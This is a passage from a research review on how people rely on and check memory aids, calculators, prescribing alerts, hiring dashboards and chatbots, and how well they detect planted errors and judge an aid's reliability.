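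Nineteen students wrote the word down but gave it 0% confidence. Perhaps they did not remember it but copied it because it was in the file, or perhaps they thought the task was to copy the file. Pereira and colleagues use a model by Goldsmith and Koriat that separates two steps. In the monitoring step, a person estimates how likely an answer is to be right. In the control step, the person decides how likely it has to be before reporting it. These students faced no penalty for writing down a doubtful word, so even a student who monitored well could report it. The unanimous copying therefore makes their monitoring of the file look worse than it was.

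Risko and colleagues avoided this problem in their third experiment, with 120 students, by asking about each word separately. With the file available, about 78% said they had heard the added word, compared with 98% for genuine words from the same list. The detection rate was therefore 22% and the false-alarm rate 2%. If one entry in a list of 20 were false, a check this accurate would reduce the share of false entries from 5% of the full list to 4% of the entries accepted. Some students may have noticed more than they reported. In an exploratory analysis, those who accepted an added word in the middle of the list took about 1.6 seconds to do so, compared with 1.1 seconds for a genuine word in that position.

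Trusting the file was still sensible. When the same students later had to recognise the words without it, they accepted only 4% of new words but rejected 30% of the genuine ones. At those rates, they would make about 5.7 errors from memory alone on a list with 19 genuine words and one false one, compared with about 1.2 with the altered file. The comparison is rough, because the later test came after a delay and included words from other lists, but the difference is large. The students were in much the same position as the junior auditor, who gained by accepting all of her decision aid's answers, including the wrong ones.

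Accepting a false entry also made later checks against memory less reliable. In the second experiment, 40 students took a surprise memory test without the file soon after the altered list. They said the added word had been on the list 60% of the time, compared with 66% for genuine words and 2.5% for new ones. Some of this was ordinary confusion between lists, since they also assigned 40% of the words from the previous list to the final one. But in the third experiment, students who had accepted the added word in the file were about twice as likely to "remember" it afterwards as those who had rejected it (54% compared with 26%). A student who then checked the file against her memory would often find that they agreed, because she had learned the false word from the file. Like the agreement between Goldman's guru and his followers, this would be little evidence that the word was genuine.

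The added word looked like all the others, so the failure did not show. Students had an independent memory of the list, but it was often too weak to expose the false word, even though they had typed the genuine ones less than a minute before. Risko and colleagues expect people to do worse in daily life, where months can pass before someone returns to a file. But the words in these lists were unrelated, so any word would have fitted, whereas "sculpture" might stand out on a shopping list.

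Past reliability was also a poor guide. Three lists of about 19 words each had given students some 57 correct entries and no false ones. Even without tampering, that is a short record, because a store in which each entry had a 1 in 20 chance of being wrong would still produce 57 correct entries in a row about 5% of the time. The students could not have predicted from any record, however long, that a researcher was about to interfere.

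### After people learn of a failure

Pereira and colleagues repeated the procedure, but after the first altered list they told each participant which word the researchers had added to the file and asked whether the participant had noticed. Another list followed, again with an added word in the middle. In their first experiment, with 32 students, 94% accepted the added word before this warning and 72% after it. All 32 accepted a neighbouring genuine word both times.

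The second experiment took place online with 160 participants, half of whom received no warning. Participants could see their saved list, but the instructions told them to type only the words they believed they had seen during study. In the warned group, the share who typed the added word fell from 78% to 41%. In the unwarned group, it fell from 65% to 58%. The starting figures differ even though both groups had been treated the same until then, so the 37-point drop probably overstates the warning's effect. Subtracting the unwarned group's 7-point drop gives an effect of 30 points, and comparing the groups only on the final list gives 17. The table gives the results as detection and false-alarm rates.

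| | Left out or rejected the added word (h) | Left out or rejected a genuine word (f) |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, before the warning | 6% | 0% |
| Experiment 1, after the warning | 28% | 0% |
| Experiment 2, before the warning | 22% | 7% |
| Experiment 2, after the warning | 59% | 10% |
| Experiment 2, no warning, first altered list | 35% | 6% |
| Experiment 2, no warning, second altered list | 42% | 12% |

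The rates for the second experiment are slightly too high because participants sometimes left out a word by oversight rather than doubt, but the pattern is still informative. After the warning, people caught many more false words and rejected few extra genuine ones, so they had become better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious. Unwarned participants had also met a false entry, but nobody had told them. On the next list they left out slightly more words of both kinds, as expected if they had become a little more reluctant to accept any word.

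Trust changes with experience, but only if people find out that the aid was wrong. After the warning, 41% still typed the added word, although they knew that someone had altered their previous list in the same way. People who were warned reported relying on the file no less than the others did, so it is unclear how those who left the word out had caught it.

Participants who left out the first added word had also typed fewer of the genuine words on the three unaltered lists, 80% compared with 93% for everyone else. It is hard to know from this exploratory analysis whether they were setting a higher standard for including a word or just typing less.

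### How offloading weakens the check

People who expect to have a file may make little effort to remember what is in it. Pereira and colleagues tested whether this makes false entries harder to catch. Their third experiment again had 160 online participants. After three ordinary lists, the researchers told half of them that they would not get their file back for the fourth. Everyone still typed the words and got the file back, with a word added. Of those who had expected the file, 66% typed the added word, compared with 44% of those who had not. When asked to pick out the added word, 54% of those who had expected the file succeeded, compared with 75% of the others.

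One explanation is that people spot a false entry because it feels less familiar than the genuine ones. Someone who relied on the file instead of studying the list may find most of the words unfamiliar, so the false one stands out less. She also knows that she made little effort to learn the list, so she does not expect its words to feel familiar. Risko and colleagues point out that people also tend to believe that computer files are reliable. When she sees a word she does not remember, she can therefore think it much more likely that she forgot it than that someone tampered with the file.

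Pereira and colleagues acknowledge another possible explanation for the result. People who had just heard that they would not get the file may have become suspicious when it appeared anyway. Better memory and greater suspicion would both make people less likely to accept a false word, and the experiment cannot fully separate the two.

Dupre and Ball looked for the missing effort by asking people what they were thinking about. Their 320 students sorted strings of letters into words and non-words. When a particular word such as "dune" appeared, they also had to remember to press the space bar and type its partner, "manor". The target words appeared only in the second half of each session. During the first half, the researchers interrupted now and then to ask whether the student was thinking about the sorting, the word pairs or something unrelated.

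Two groups had reminders on the screen throughout the second half of the first session, and a third group had none. Before the second session, the researchers told one reminder group that the reminders would certainly appear again and the other that there was a 50% chance. In that session, students who were told the reminders were certain reported thinking about the word pairs at 13% to 16% of the interruptions, compared with 30% to 32% for those told there was a 50% chance and 36% to 45% for those without reminders.

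The groups had not differed in this way in the first session, even though the researchers had already promised reminders to two of them. Students apparently stopped keeping the word pairs in mind only after they had seen the reminders work. Both reminder groups had seen them work perfectly, but the students who heard that the chance of a reminder was now 50% kept the pairs in mind much more than those who felt sure of getting one. As with the rotation knob, people considered both what others told them about the aid and how well it had worked.

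Dupre and Ball distinguish *duplicative* offloading, in which a person stores information but also remembers it, from *substitutive* offloading, in which she relies on the store alone. They compare the first to backing up a file to the cloud and the second to moving it there to free up space. Substitutive offloading saves more effort but leaves less to fall back on. When the researchers withheld the reminders in the second session, students who had been sure of them gave the right response 15% of the time, compared with 29% for those who had never had reminders. The evidence for this difference is weak, since the Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, was only 2.8 to 1 in its favour. The students may also have done badly because the missing reminders surprised them. There is much stronger evidence that they thought less about the pairs.

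Duplicative offloading preserves the memory trace that a check needs, but it requires much of the effort that the aid was supposed to save. The same choice arises with inferences. A doctor who works out a dose before asking a chatbot can compare its answer with her own, but if she asks first, she may never do the calculation. Bainbridge expected operators to lose their skills over years of watching automatic systems, but within minutes, people in the list experiments lost part of their ability to check because they paid less attention to what they typed.

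### Teaching people how good their memory is

People can learn to choose better when to use memory aids. In *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, Ngai and Gilbert (2026) had people drag numbered circles off a screen in order, and remember to move a few of them to a particular side when their turn came. Participants could rely on memory or set a reminder by placing a circle near the correct side as soon as it appeared. Each correct response earned 10 points from memory and a smaller, varying number with reminders. If a person is right a share m of the time from memory and a share r of the time with reminders, the two options earn the same on average when a correct response with reminders is worth 10m/r points. For someone who gets 60% right from memory and 100% with reminders, that is 6 points. Earlier studies had found that people tend to choose reminders even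 when they would earn more from memory.

Ngai and Gilbert trained participants with five practice trials. On each trial, participants predicted how well they would remember and then learned how well they had done. In a first experiment with 164 people, those who had the training judged their memory more accurately afterwards and made better choices about reminders. The same was true in a second experiment with 416 people, in which making predictions without feedback did not help. An earlier version of the training by Engeler and Gilbert, with nine trials, had improved people's predictions but not their choices. Ngai and Gilbert added a small bonus for high scores and used a more sensitive task, and either change may explain why they found an effect on choices.

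Other attempts to change how people use aids by changing their confidence have had mixed results. Ngai and Gilbert describe experiments in which encouraging feedback or easy practice made people more confident in their memory. Participants then set fewer reminders, although their memory was no better. In another study, false feedback about how participants compared with their peers changed their confidence but not their use of an aid.

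The training taught people about m, their own accuracy, but not about r, the accuracy they could achieve with reminders. In this task r was close to 1, so misjudging it would have made little difference. With a less dependable aid, r matters as much as m. If reminders worked only 80% of the time, the person who gets 60% right from memory should want at least 7.5 points before using them. If she still believed they were perfect, she would accept an offer of 7 and earn an average of 5.6 points per circle instead of 6. Feedback could correct that mistake too, because the computer can check where every circle should go. A patient who asks a chatbot for a dose has nobody to score the answer, and researchers have had to study separately whether people can judge an aid's reliability without such a score.

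## Calculators and decision aids that gave wrong answers, 2017 to 2023

Someone who accepts a wrong answer from a machine may not have checked it, or may have checked it and missed the mistake. Only a missed mistake is evidence that the answer was hard to check, because someone who didn't check might have caught the error easily. Between 2017 and 2023, three teams gave people a calculator, prescribing software and a hiring tool that were set up to make mistakes. Their records can be used to estimate, at least roughly, how often people didn't check and how often they checked but missed the mistake.

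The detection rate h combines the two. Let a be the share of users who carry out a check when the output is wrong, d the share of those users who catch the error, and d₀ the share of the remaining users who notice it anyway, perhaps because the answer looks odd. Then

h = a·d + (1 − a)·d₀

A low h can mean that few people check (a is small) or that their checks fail (d is small). A prompt or a more convenient reference might fix the first problem, but fixing the second may require knowledge the user lacks.

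### A calculator with planted errors

For *When calculators lie* (2019), LaCour, Cantú and Davis told 240 students at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette that they were helping to test a tutoring program. The students worked through six arithmetic problems with an on-screen calculator. For half of them, the calculator added 15% to the answers to the third and fifth problems and rounded the result to a whole number. It gave 1,994 minus 1,942 as 60 instead of 52, and 6,766 divided by 12 as 648 instead of 563.83.

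The researchers counted a student as suspicious if she used the calculator for the whole problem and then either entered the right answer in place of the displayed one or retyped the calculation. By this measure, 20 of 94 users (21%) were suspicious on the subtraction and 8 of 109 (7%) on the division. False alarms were rare. Among students with a working calculator, 1.7% retyped the subtraction and none retyped the division. When the researchers asked for feedback at the end, four of the 120 students with the faulty calculator mentioned suspicion.

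Even these low rates may overstate how often students detected the error. A student who retyped the problem counted as suspicious even if she then accepted the wrong answer. Retyping could reveal a typing mistake but not a faulty calculator, because the calculator repeated its error every time. The rates could also be too low, since they leave out students who had doubts but did nothing about them.

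Studies 2 and 3, with 120 and 122 students at Texas Tech University, used larger errors. The calculator added 120% to the answers on the same two problems. On two extra problems, its answers broke basic rules of arithmetic: the product of two negative numbers was negative, and 0.5 times 0.9 was larger than either number. Study 3 repeated Study 2 but offered students a chance of a prize for good performance.

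| Problem | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 (with prize) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,994 − 1,942 = 52 | 21% (shown as 60) | 61%, 53 of 87 (shown as 114) | 55%, 53 of 96 |
| 6,766 ÷ 12 = 563.83 | 7% (shown as 648) | 15%, 16 of 110 (shown as about 1,240) | 30%, 28 of 94 |
| −9 × −7 = 63 | not used | 58%, 42 of 72 (shown as −63) | 39%, 29 of 75 |
| 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | not used | 26%, 26 of 99 (shown as 3.45) | 38%, 36 of 94 |

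The percentages are calculated from the numbers of students. The paper prints 52.2% and 38.3% for the first two problems in Study 3, but these figures do not match its counts.

Errors that broke a rule did not stand out more than errors of size, contrary to what LaCour and colleagues had expected. The wording of the problem mattered more. Half the students saw the subtraction as bare numbers, and the other half had to work out how old their grandmother was in 1994 if she was born in 1942. With the 15% error, the wording made no clear difference, perhaps because the wrong answer, 60, is a plausible age for a grandmother. With the 120% error, which made the grandmother 114, concrete wording in the subtraction and division problems multiplied the odds of suspicion by about eight in Study 2, and by more in Study 3. In an analysis of all three studies, there was no clear sign that the larger error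 raised suspicion when students saw only bare numbers.

Students therefore seem to have checked the answer against what they knew about grandmothers more than against the arithmetic. Such general knowledge could not help people check the unrelated words in Risko and colleagues' lists, and it does not protect against answers that are wrong but plausible, as the 15% error was.

More numerate students were just as likely as others to use the calculator, but they were more likely to notice when something was wrong. Each extra point on a 28-question numeracy test raised the odds of suspicion on these two problems by 13% to 27%, depending on the study.

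Study 3 offered $5 gift cards to 12 of the top 15% of students. Its students scored higher on the numeracy questions than those in the earlier studies (16.6 on average, compared with 14.4), but they were no more suspicious of the calculator than the students in Study 2. This is a weak test of motivation, because the prizes came to about 50 cents per student and the researchers did not randomly assign people to the paid and unpaid studies.

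### Not checking and not knowing

University students can easily subtract 1,942 from 1,994. They could even reject an answer of 60 without doing the full subtraction, because 4 minus 2 is 2, so the answer must end in 2. Most of the 74 users in Study 1 who showed no suspicion therefore probably did not check the answer at all. LaCour and colleagues cite earlier research in which students almost never estimated an answer before calculating it and tended not to evaluate it afterwards.

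The division problem is less clear-cut. A student could reject 648 by noticing that 12 times 600 is 7,200, already more than 6,766, but that takes more effort and some practice in estimating. The low detection rate could mean that students didn't check the answer, that they checked and missed the error, or some of each.

Another problem in Study 2, for which the calculator worked properly, illustrates an inability to catch errors. Students had to simplify −5.25², which by convention means the negative of 5.25 squared. Only 7 of 120 got it right. Most students multiplied 5.25 by itself on the calculator, and nearly all of those then gave a positive answer, apparently believing that the minus sign applied twice and cancelled out. A student with that misunderstanding could check her answer repeatedly without finding the error.

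Students who were suspicious on the third problem were also no less likely than others to use the calculator on the next three. They may have blamed their own typing, which is a sensible guess when a calculator displays something odd. But if people blame themselves for an aid's mistakes, they will not learn from experience that the aid is unreliable. Users of the rotation knob did learn this, perhaps because they could see that the fault was not theirs.

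### Automation bias and verification complexity

Researchers who study cockpits, factories and hospitals use the term automation bias for relying on an automated cue instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. It can lead to an *omission error*, in which a person overlooks a problem because the aid did not flag it, or a *commission error*, in which she follows wrong advice. Automation bias is one cause of overreliance, and lack of knowledge is another. A patient may study a chatbot's dosing advice carefully and still accept a wrong dose because she does not know enough to recognize the error.

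Decision aids can cause errors and still be useful. In *Automation bias*, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) reviewed the research with a focus on health care. They noted that most studies found that decision support improved overall performance, but that researchers often failed to recognise the new errors it could introduce.

Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, found that automation bias occurred even when people had only one task to do. Human factors specialists had mostly believed that it arose only when people had several tasks at once. In single tasks, it typically occurred when people were diagnosing a problem rather than monitoring a system, and when verification complexity, the difficulty of establishing that the automation is working correctly, was high. An operator watching a gauge with a marked danger zone can see at a glance whether an alarm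 should have sounded. A radiologist checking a computer's reading of a mammogram has to examine the image, which is much of the work of making the diagnosis without help.

This resembles the mildest version of the verification asymmetry, in which inferences take more work to check than stored facts. However, verification complexity does not depend on whether the output existed before the user asked for it. Monitoring can also be hard to verify. In an experiment by Bailey and Scerbo, people monitored a system less well when they had to compare raw numbers with memorised critical values than when the gauges showed the critical regions. Verification complexity could also explain why multitasking matters, since the work of checking seems to add up across tasks.

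The review's evidence for the idea is indirect. The studies it compared differed in many ways besides verification complexity, and few reported whether the bias was statistically significant compared with a group with no aid.

### Prescribing with wrong alerts

In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi, Coiera and colleagues (2017) asked 120 medical students in their last two years of study to prescribe drugs for nine invented patients on a simulated system. Each patient's list of drugs included one that was dangerous for that patient. A pharmacist rated one of the nine errors as potentially lethal and five as serious.

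The system gave no alerts for three of the patients and correctly warned about the dangerous drug for another three. For the rest, it failed to mention the dangerous drug and warned about a safe one instead, so each student could make an omission error, a commission error or both. The researchers told students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always double-check them in a drug reference they could open within the system.

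The simpler scenarios required three drugs and contained six pieces of relevant information, while the more complex ones required eight drugs and contained 17 pieces.

| Share of students who | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| prescribed the dangerous drug, simpler scenario | 45.8% | 7.5% | 79.2% |
| prescribed the dangerous drug, complex scenario | 48.3% | 9.2% | 75.0% |
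| withheld the safe drug, simpler scenario | 3.3% | 4.2% | 69.2% |
| withheld the safe drug, complex scenario | 12.5% | 10.0% | 64.2% |

Compared with no alerts, wrong alerts raised omission errors by 33 percentage points in the simpler scenarios and 27 in the complex ones. They raised commission errors by 66 and 52 points. In a third set of scenarios, the system interrupted students with another task while they read about a drug, which made no clear difference to either kind of error.

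If an alert system is usually right, its benefits can outweigh these harms. Averaged over the simpler and complex scenarios, students made 55 of these errors per 100 scenarios without alerts, 15 with correct alerts and 144 with wrong ones. If both kinds of error are equally bad, and students behave the same however often the alerts are wrong, alerts reduce the total number of errors as long as they are wrong in fewer than about 31% of scenarios. In the experiment, they were wrong in half the scenarios that had them. The students had heard that the alerts were highly accurate, and the researchers did not debrief them until the end, so students who didn't notice the wrong alerts themselves had little chance of learning that this was untrue.

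Complexity made little difference. When alerts were wrong, omission and commission errors were both slightly less common in the complex scenarios, but neither difference was statistically significant. This is evidence against a simple form of the asymmetry, in which people miss more of an aid's errors whenever there is more to check. Lyell and colleagues caution that the two levels of complexity may have been too similar, because students without alerts missed nearly half the errors at both. The complex scenarios also had more drugs and facts to compare but didn't require longer chains of reasoning. In both kinds of scenario, students had to connect one drug with another on the list or with something in the patient's history to catch the planted error, so the experiment provides little evidence about inferences that take many steps to check.

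### Who opened the drug reference

Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019), in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, describe an experiment in which students could check alerts, which are machine-generated recommendations about a particular patient, by looking up stored facts in a reference. A pharmacist had confirmed that the reference contained clear and sufficient information to identify every error. The researchers used the system's logs to see who had consulted the reference, excluding scenarios with interruptions.

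Students opened the page for the dangerous drug in 37 of 240 scenarios with wrong alerts and in 113 of 240 with no alerts. The logs provide the values needed to calculate h.

| | No alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Opened the page for the dangerous drug (a) | 47% | 15% |
| Caught the error after opening it (d) | 65% | 54% |
| Caught the error without opening it (d₀) | 43% | 17% |
| Caught the error overall (h) | 53% | 23% |

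Of the 185 dangerous prescriptions that students made with wrong alerts, 168 (91%) came from students who had not opened the page. But if students with wrong alerts had opened the page as often as those without alerts, and d and d₀ had stayed at 54% and 17%, the overall detection rate would have risen only from 23% to about 35%. Fewer lookups therefore account for around 12 of the 30 percentage points between the two conditions. Much of the rest comes from students who did not open the page and, with no alert to warn them, were also less likely to spot the danger from their own knowledge.

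This calculation is rough because students chose whether to open the page. Those who did may have been more careful or may already have suspected the drug, so requiring everyone to open it might have raised detection by less than calculated.

The wrong alerts may also have drawn students to the wrong page. Each one offered direct access to information about the drug it named, which was the safe one. When the alert correctly named the dangerous drug, students opened its page in 44% of scenarios, almost as often as without alerts. When no alert appears, a user has nothing to click on and no particular reason to look.

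Some students checked the reference and still made the mistake. When the alerts were wrong, 17 of the 37 who opened the page for the dangerous drug still prescribed it. Of those who opened the page for the safe drug that the alert had warned against, 46% still withheld it, although the page contradicted the alert. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* relates this to "looking-but-not-seeing", in which people look at information without processing it properly. Students who made omission errors also spent slightly less of their time reading the reference (25%, compared with 28% for those who did not), so some of these checks may have been cursory.

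A lookup can therefore be less reliable than the invented example in the first section, which only involved comparing two copies of the same number. These students had to find a warning on a page and recognise that it applied to their patient, which is closer to judging whether a source supports a conclusion. They were also less experienced than most prescribers, so the theory of technology dominance would predict a greater risk of poor decisions.

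*Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) asked 68 novice and 12 experienced physicians to think aloud while diagnosing cases with an AI system that gave both right and wrong advice. This provided some evidence of how they interpreted what they read, which logs of opened pages do not record. Physicians often made wrong diagnoses when they failed to monitor their own reasoning or the system, and some based their decisions on beliefs rather than the data. This suggests that a doctor can work on a case at length without testing the advice.

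### Warning people about errors

Warning people that an aid makes mistakes might lead more of them to check its output. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Check the box!* with 93 participants, nearly all of them students, who played the part of recruiters. They chose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs, using a dashboard that rated each applicant's suitability. The researchers had planted three errors in each set of ratings. Two applicants scored too high although they lacked an essential requirement, and one scored too low because the dashboard did not recognise the applicant's degree.

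One group received only basic instructions. A second group also learned that similar systems had made errors and that it was essential to verify the ratings. A third group read that European data protection law made them responsible for the decision, and that they would have to explain their choices afterwards.

The warning about errors increased some kinds of checking. For the first job, warned participants opened an average of 15 pages detailing applicants' education, abilities and personality, compared with 8 in the group with basic instructions. For the second job, they spent 32 seconds reading transcripts of applicants' conversations with a chatbot, compared with 15. Most other measures of checking showed no significant difference, and the message about responsibility had no significant effect on any of them.

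The extra checking did not lead to better choices. Warned participants picked an average of 4.39 of the five suitable applicants for each job, while those with basic instructions picked 4.10 for the first job and 4.46 for the second. Neither difference was statistically significant. Across all participants, people who looked at more of the detailed pages tended to choose better, but this may be because they were more diligent or more interested in the task.

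Warned participants rated their own decisions higher, at 4.3 out of 5 compared with 3.7. This is not necessarily overconfidence, because two of the four questions behind the rating asked whether they had considered all the information and whether they had accepted the dashboard's assessments without checking. People who had checked more could truthfully score themselves higher. Studies with language models have found similar problems. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians showed automation bias when a model was wrong. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes an experiment in which clinicians became more confident even when a conversational system led them from a right answer to a wrong one.

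Kupfer and colleagues acknowledge that their task may have been too easy to reveal a benefit. Every group chose more than four of the five suitable applicants, which left little room for improvement. Most people had evidently checked enough to do well without a warning. The study also had no group that worked without the dashboard, so it cannot show how much the planted errors misled anyone.

Some of the extra checking was also misdirected. Participants could discover the planted errors only on the pages about applicants' backgrounds, but for the second job the significant increase in checking was in the chatbot transcripts, which covered personality. The warning told them to check all the relevant information without saying what kind of mistake to expect. The medical students had received similarly general advice to double-check every alert, and when alerts were wrong they opened the relevant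 page in 15% of scenarios. In Pereira and colleagues' experiments, the warning that did improve detection named the exact word that people had missed.

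## Estimating an aid's reliability without knowing the right answers, 2019 to 2026

A student in the prescribing experiment could have learned how often the alerts were wrong by checking them against the drug reference over enough scenarios. Someone who asks a chatbot for a conclusion may have no such reference and may only be able to compare its answers with her own. What she can learn from this comparison depends on how often she is right and whether she and the chatbot make the same mistakes.

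### Looking up a sample

Suppose an aid returns stored facts, such as maximum doses, and gets 90% of them right. A user looks up 100 of its answers, chosen at random. Her estimate of r, the share of the aid's answers that are right, will have a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100), or 3 percentage points, so it will usually fall between 84% and 96%. A pharmacist's estimate from the same sample would be no more accurate, because comparing the aid's dose with the published one takes no knowledge of pharmacology.

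The sample has to be random. If the user looks up only the answers that seem odd, she learns nothing about errors that look plausible. The result also applies only to the kind of question she sampled. An aid that copies 90% of maximum doses correctly may be much worse at working out a dose for a patient with kidney disease. Specialists could score 100 of those derived doses, which would be just as informative, but she would have to find and pay them.

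### What agreement reveals

Now suppose that nobody can supply the right answers. The user and the aid both answer a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a drug is safe for a particular patient. The user is right with probability p and the aid with probability r. Their errors are independent, so knowing that one of them is wrong says nothing about whether the other is. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which gives an agreement rate of

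A = pr + (1 − p)(1 − r)

This formula appears in a study of trust in advisers by Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*. A user who knows p and has counted A can rearrange it to find the aid's accuracy:

r = (A + p − 1) / (2p − 1)

When the aid's accuracy, r, rises by one percentage point, the user's rate of agreement with it, A, rises by 2p − 1 points, where p is the user's own accuracy. If the user is always right, she agrees with the aid as often as it is right. If she is guessing, she agrees with every aid half the time. The table compares an aid that is right 90% of the time with one that is right 70% of the time.

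| | Looks up every answer | Right 90% of the time (p = 0.9) | Right 60% of the time (p = 0.6) | Guesses (p = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the better aid | 90% | 82% | 58% | 50% |
| Agreement with the worse aid | 70% | 66% | 54% | 50% |
| Gap in percentage points | 20 | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| Answers needed from each aid | about 30 | about 58 | about 1,230 | no number is enough |

The last row shows the number of answers at which the gap is twice its standard error, if the two aids answer different questions. This number grows with the inverse square of the gap. The gap at p = 0.6 is a quarter of the gap at p = 0.9, so the smaller gap alone would require 16 times as many answers. The less accurate user needs about 21 times as many because agreement rates near 50% also vary more by chance. At one question a day, she would need more than three years to collect enough answers from one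 aid, and its developer would probably have updated it by then.

Yes-or-no questions are an especially hard case because two parties who are both wrong must agree. When there are many possible answers, wrong ones seldom coincide. With 11 options and errors spread evenly among the wrong ones, a user who is right half the time would agree with the better aid on about 46% of questions and with the worse aid on about 37%. But people are often right much less than half the time on open questions. For example, the metformin patient would rarely give the same dose as any chatbot, good or bad.

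A user can do better if she knows which of her own answers to trust. Suppose the person who is right 60% of the time is right on 90% of a recognisable quarter of the questions and guesses on the rest. She can compare the aids on that quarter alone. She would need about 58 of those questions per aid, or 232 questions in all, instead of 1,230. Pescetelli and Yeung propose that people do something like this without consciously using a formula. If someone is 80% sure of her answer and her adviser disagrees, she should give the adviser a 20% chance of being right on that question. If she is only 55% sure, the disagreement should hardly lower her opinion of the adviser.

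However, she learns only how accurate the aid is on questions she could have answered herself. It may be less accurate on the questions she can't answer, which are the ones she most needs it for.

### Misjudging one's own accuracy

The formula treats p and r alike, so the user cannot tell from the agreement rate whether she or the aid makes more mistakes. A rate of 58% could mean that she is right 60% of the time and the aid 90%, or the reverse. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), a paper on how people audit AI outputs, similarly concludes that one judgement per output from a human checker is generally not enough to determine the AI's accuracy if nobody knows how reliable the checker is. If experts have settled the right answers for some examples, those examples can be used to measure the checker's error rates and correct for them.

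Suppose a user is right 60% of the time but believes she is right 80% of the time. She agrees with the better aid on 58% of questions, so she calculates its accuracy as (0.58 + 0.8 − 1) / (2 × 0.8 − 1), or about 63%. Even an aid that never made a mistake would agree with her only 60% of the time, and she would rate it at 67%. She would therefore conclude that she was better than any aid whose errors were independent of hers, and collecting more answers would only make her more certain.

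Using an aid may encourage this mistake. *Harder Than You Think* reports eight experiments, with 2,440 people in total, on how outside help makes people overconfident in their own ability. Participants judged themselves more accurately when the help was delayed or when they had to choose to get it.

If the user reads the aid's answer before forming her own and adopts it, she always agrees with every aid, so she can't use her agreement to estimate r. If she adopts the answer to half the questions and works out the rest independently, the gap between the two aids is half as large. A doctor who works out a dose before asking a chatbot is therefore more likely to learn how reliable the chatbot is and to catch an error in that dose.

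### Shared errors and rare errors

The formula also fails if the user and the aid tend to be wrong about the same things. A doctor and a chatbot that have both learned an outdated dosing rule will agree whenever the rule applies, and the doctor will take this as evidence that the chatbot is reliable. If their errors are independent, a user who is right more than half the time should expect to agree with the aid no more often than she is right. A doctor who is right about 70% of the time but agrees with a chatbot 90% of the time should therefore suspect that they share mistakes, or that she is copying it. This check also requires her to know her own accuracy.

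Consulting another aid helps only if its errors are independent too. With three independent parties, each right more than half the time, the three pairwise agreement rates determine everyone's accuracy. But if the user consults two chatbots that are each right 90% of the time and always give the same answer, the same calculation would put both chatbots at 100%. It would also count every disagreement as the user's error, and lower her estimated accuracy from 60% to 58%.

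Rare errors make an aid's reliability hard to estimate, even when the errors are independent. If an aid is wrong 2% of the time, a user who catches every error needs about 35 outputs to have an even chance of noticing at least one (1 − 0.98³⁵ ≈ 0.5). A user who catches 20% of errors needs about 173. If this second user also objects to 2% of correct answers, she will have raised three or four false alarms by then, so the one real error will be hard to distinguish from them.

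A clean record is weak evidence of an aid's reliability when the user misses most errors. Even if the aid were wrong 15% of the time, a user who catches 20% of errors would have about a 5% chance of detecting none in 100 outputs.

### When someone else keeps the score

People respond to an aid's score when they receive one. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) reports experiments in which participants read about pairs of people who had met at a speed-dating event and predicted whether one would want to see the other again. They then saw a computer model's prediction and could change their answer. Nobody told them which individual predictions were right, but after 20 of the 40 predictions a screen showed how many they and the model had each got right.

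The first experiment had 1,994 participants. Some read that the model's accuracy in earlier tests had been 60%, 70%, 90% or 95%, and others received no information about it. The researchers had built four models that achieved these accuracies on 500 other cases. On the 40 cases in the experiment, the four models made identical predictions, which were right 80% of the time in the first half. Before the score appeared, participants switched to the model's answer more often if they had read that its accuracy was 90% or 95%. The stated accuracy explained about 6% of the variation in how often people switched before they saw the score, and about 1.4% afterward.

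Giving some weight to both figures was reasonable. A score from 20 predictions has a standard error of about 9 percentage points when the true accuracy is 80%, so a test on 500 cases is still useful, at least if those cases resemble the new ones.

In the third experiment, with 1,042 participants, Yin and colleagues set the model's score on the first 20 predictions at 55%, 80% or 100%, and kept its predictions on the remaining 20 the same. The score affected how often participants followed the model, both when its stated accuracy was 50% and when it was 90%. An exploratory analysis of the earlier experiments suggested that people compared the model's score with their own and trusted it more if its score was higher, unless it had fallen well short of its stated accuracy.

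People can misread a score, though. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), a study of deception detection, found that telling people a machine's accuracy increased their trust in it even when the figure was only 50%. Explaining the figure in terms of frequencies removed almost all of this effect. In the speed-dating experiment, by contrast, people told that the model was 60% accurate did not follow it significantly more than those told nothing about its accuracy.

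An aid can also give another kind of score, its confidence in each answer. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), people at first acted as if an AI that reported 50% confidence was right about 65% of the time, according to a model fitted to their behaviour. After 50 trials, their estimates closely matched how often the AI was right at each level of confidence, even when it consistently overstated or understated its confidence. A user who could not tell which answers were right could not make this correction.

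These experiments support the assumption that trust changes with experience, but they do not show that people can track how often an aid is right by themselves. In the speed-dating experiments, the screen did this for participants, much as the agency following 100,000 patients could track a drug's results for its users.

### When users have to judge for themselves

Pescetelli and Yeung studied how people judge advisers when they are not told how accurate those advisers are. In their first experiment, 46 participants saw two boxes of dots for 0.16 seconds and judged which had more. A virtual adviser then gave an opinion, and participants could revise their answer. Two advisers were right 80% of the time and two were right 60% of the time. Half the participants heard a tone after every wrong final answer, and the others received no feedback on individual answers.

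The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that participants were right about 71% of the time. At that accuracy, the formula predicts they would agree with a good adviser on about 62% of trials and with a poor one on about 54%. Participants met each adviser 100 times, so the standard error of the difference between two advisers' agreement rates was about 7 points, nearly as large as the predicted 8-point gap. Participants should therefore have been able to learn only a little without feedback.

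The results broadly fit this. Participants without feedback changed their answers more in response to the accurate advisers, but the difference in their reported trust was not statistically significant. Feedback did not clearly change the effect of accuracy on either measure, but each group had only 23 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference.

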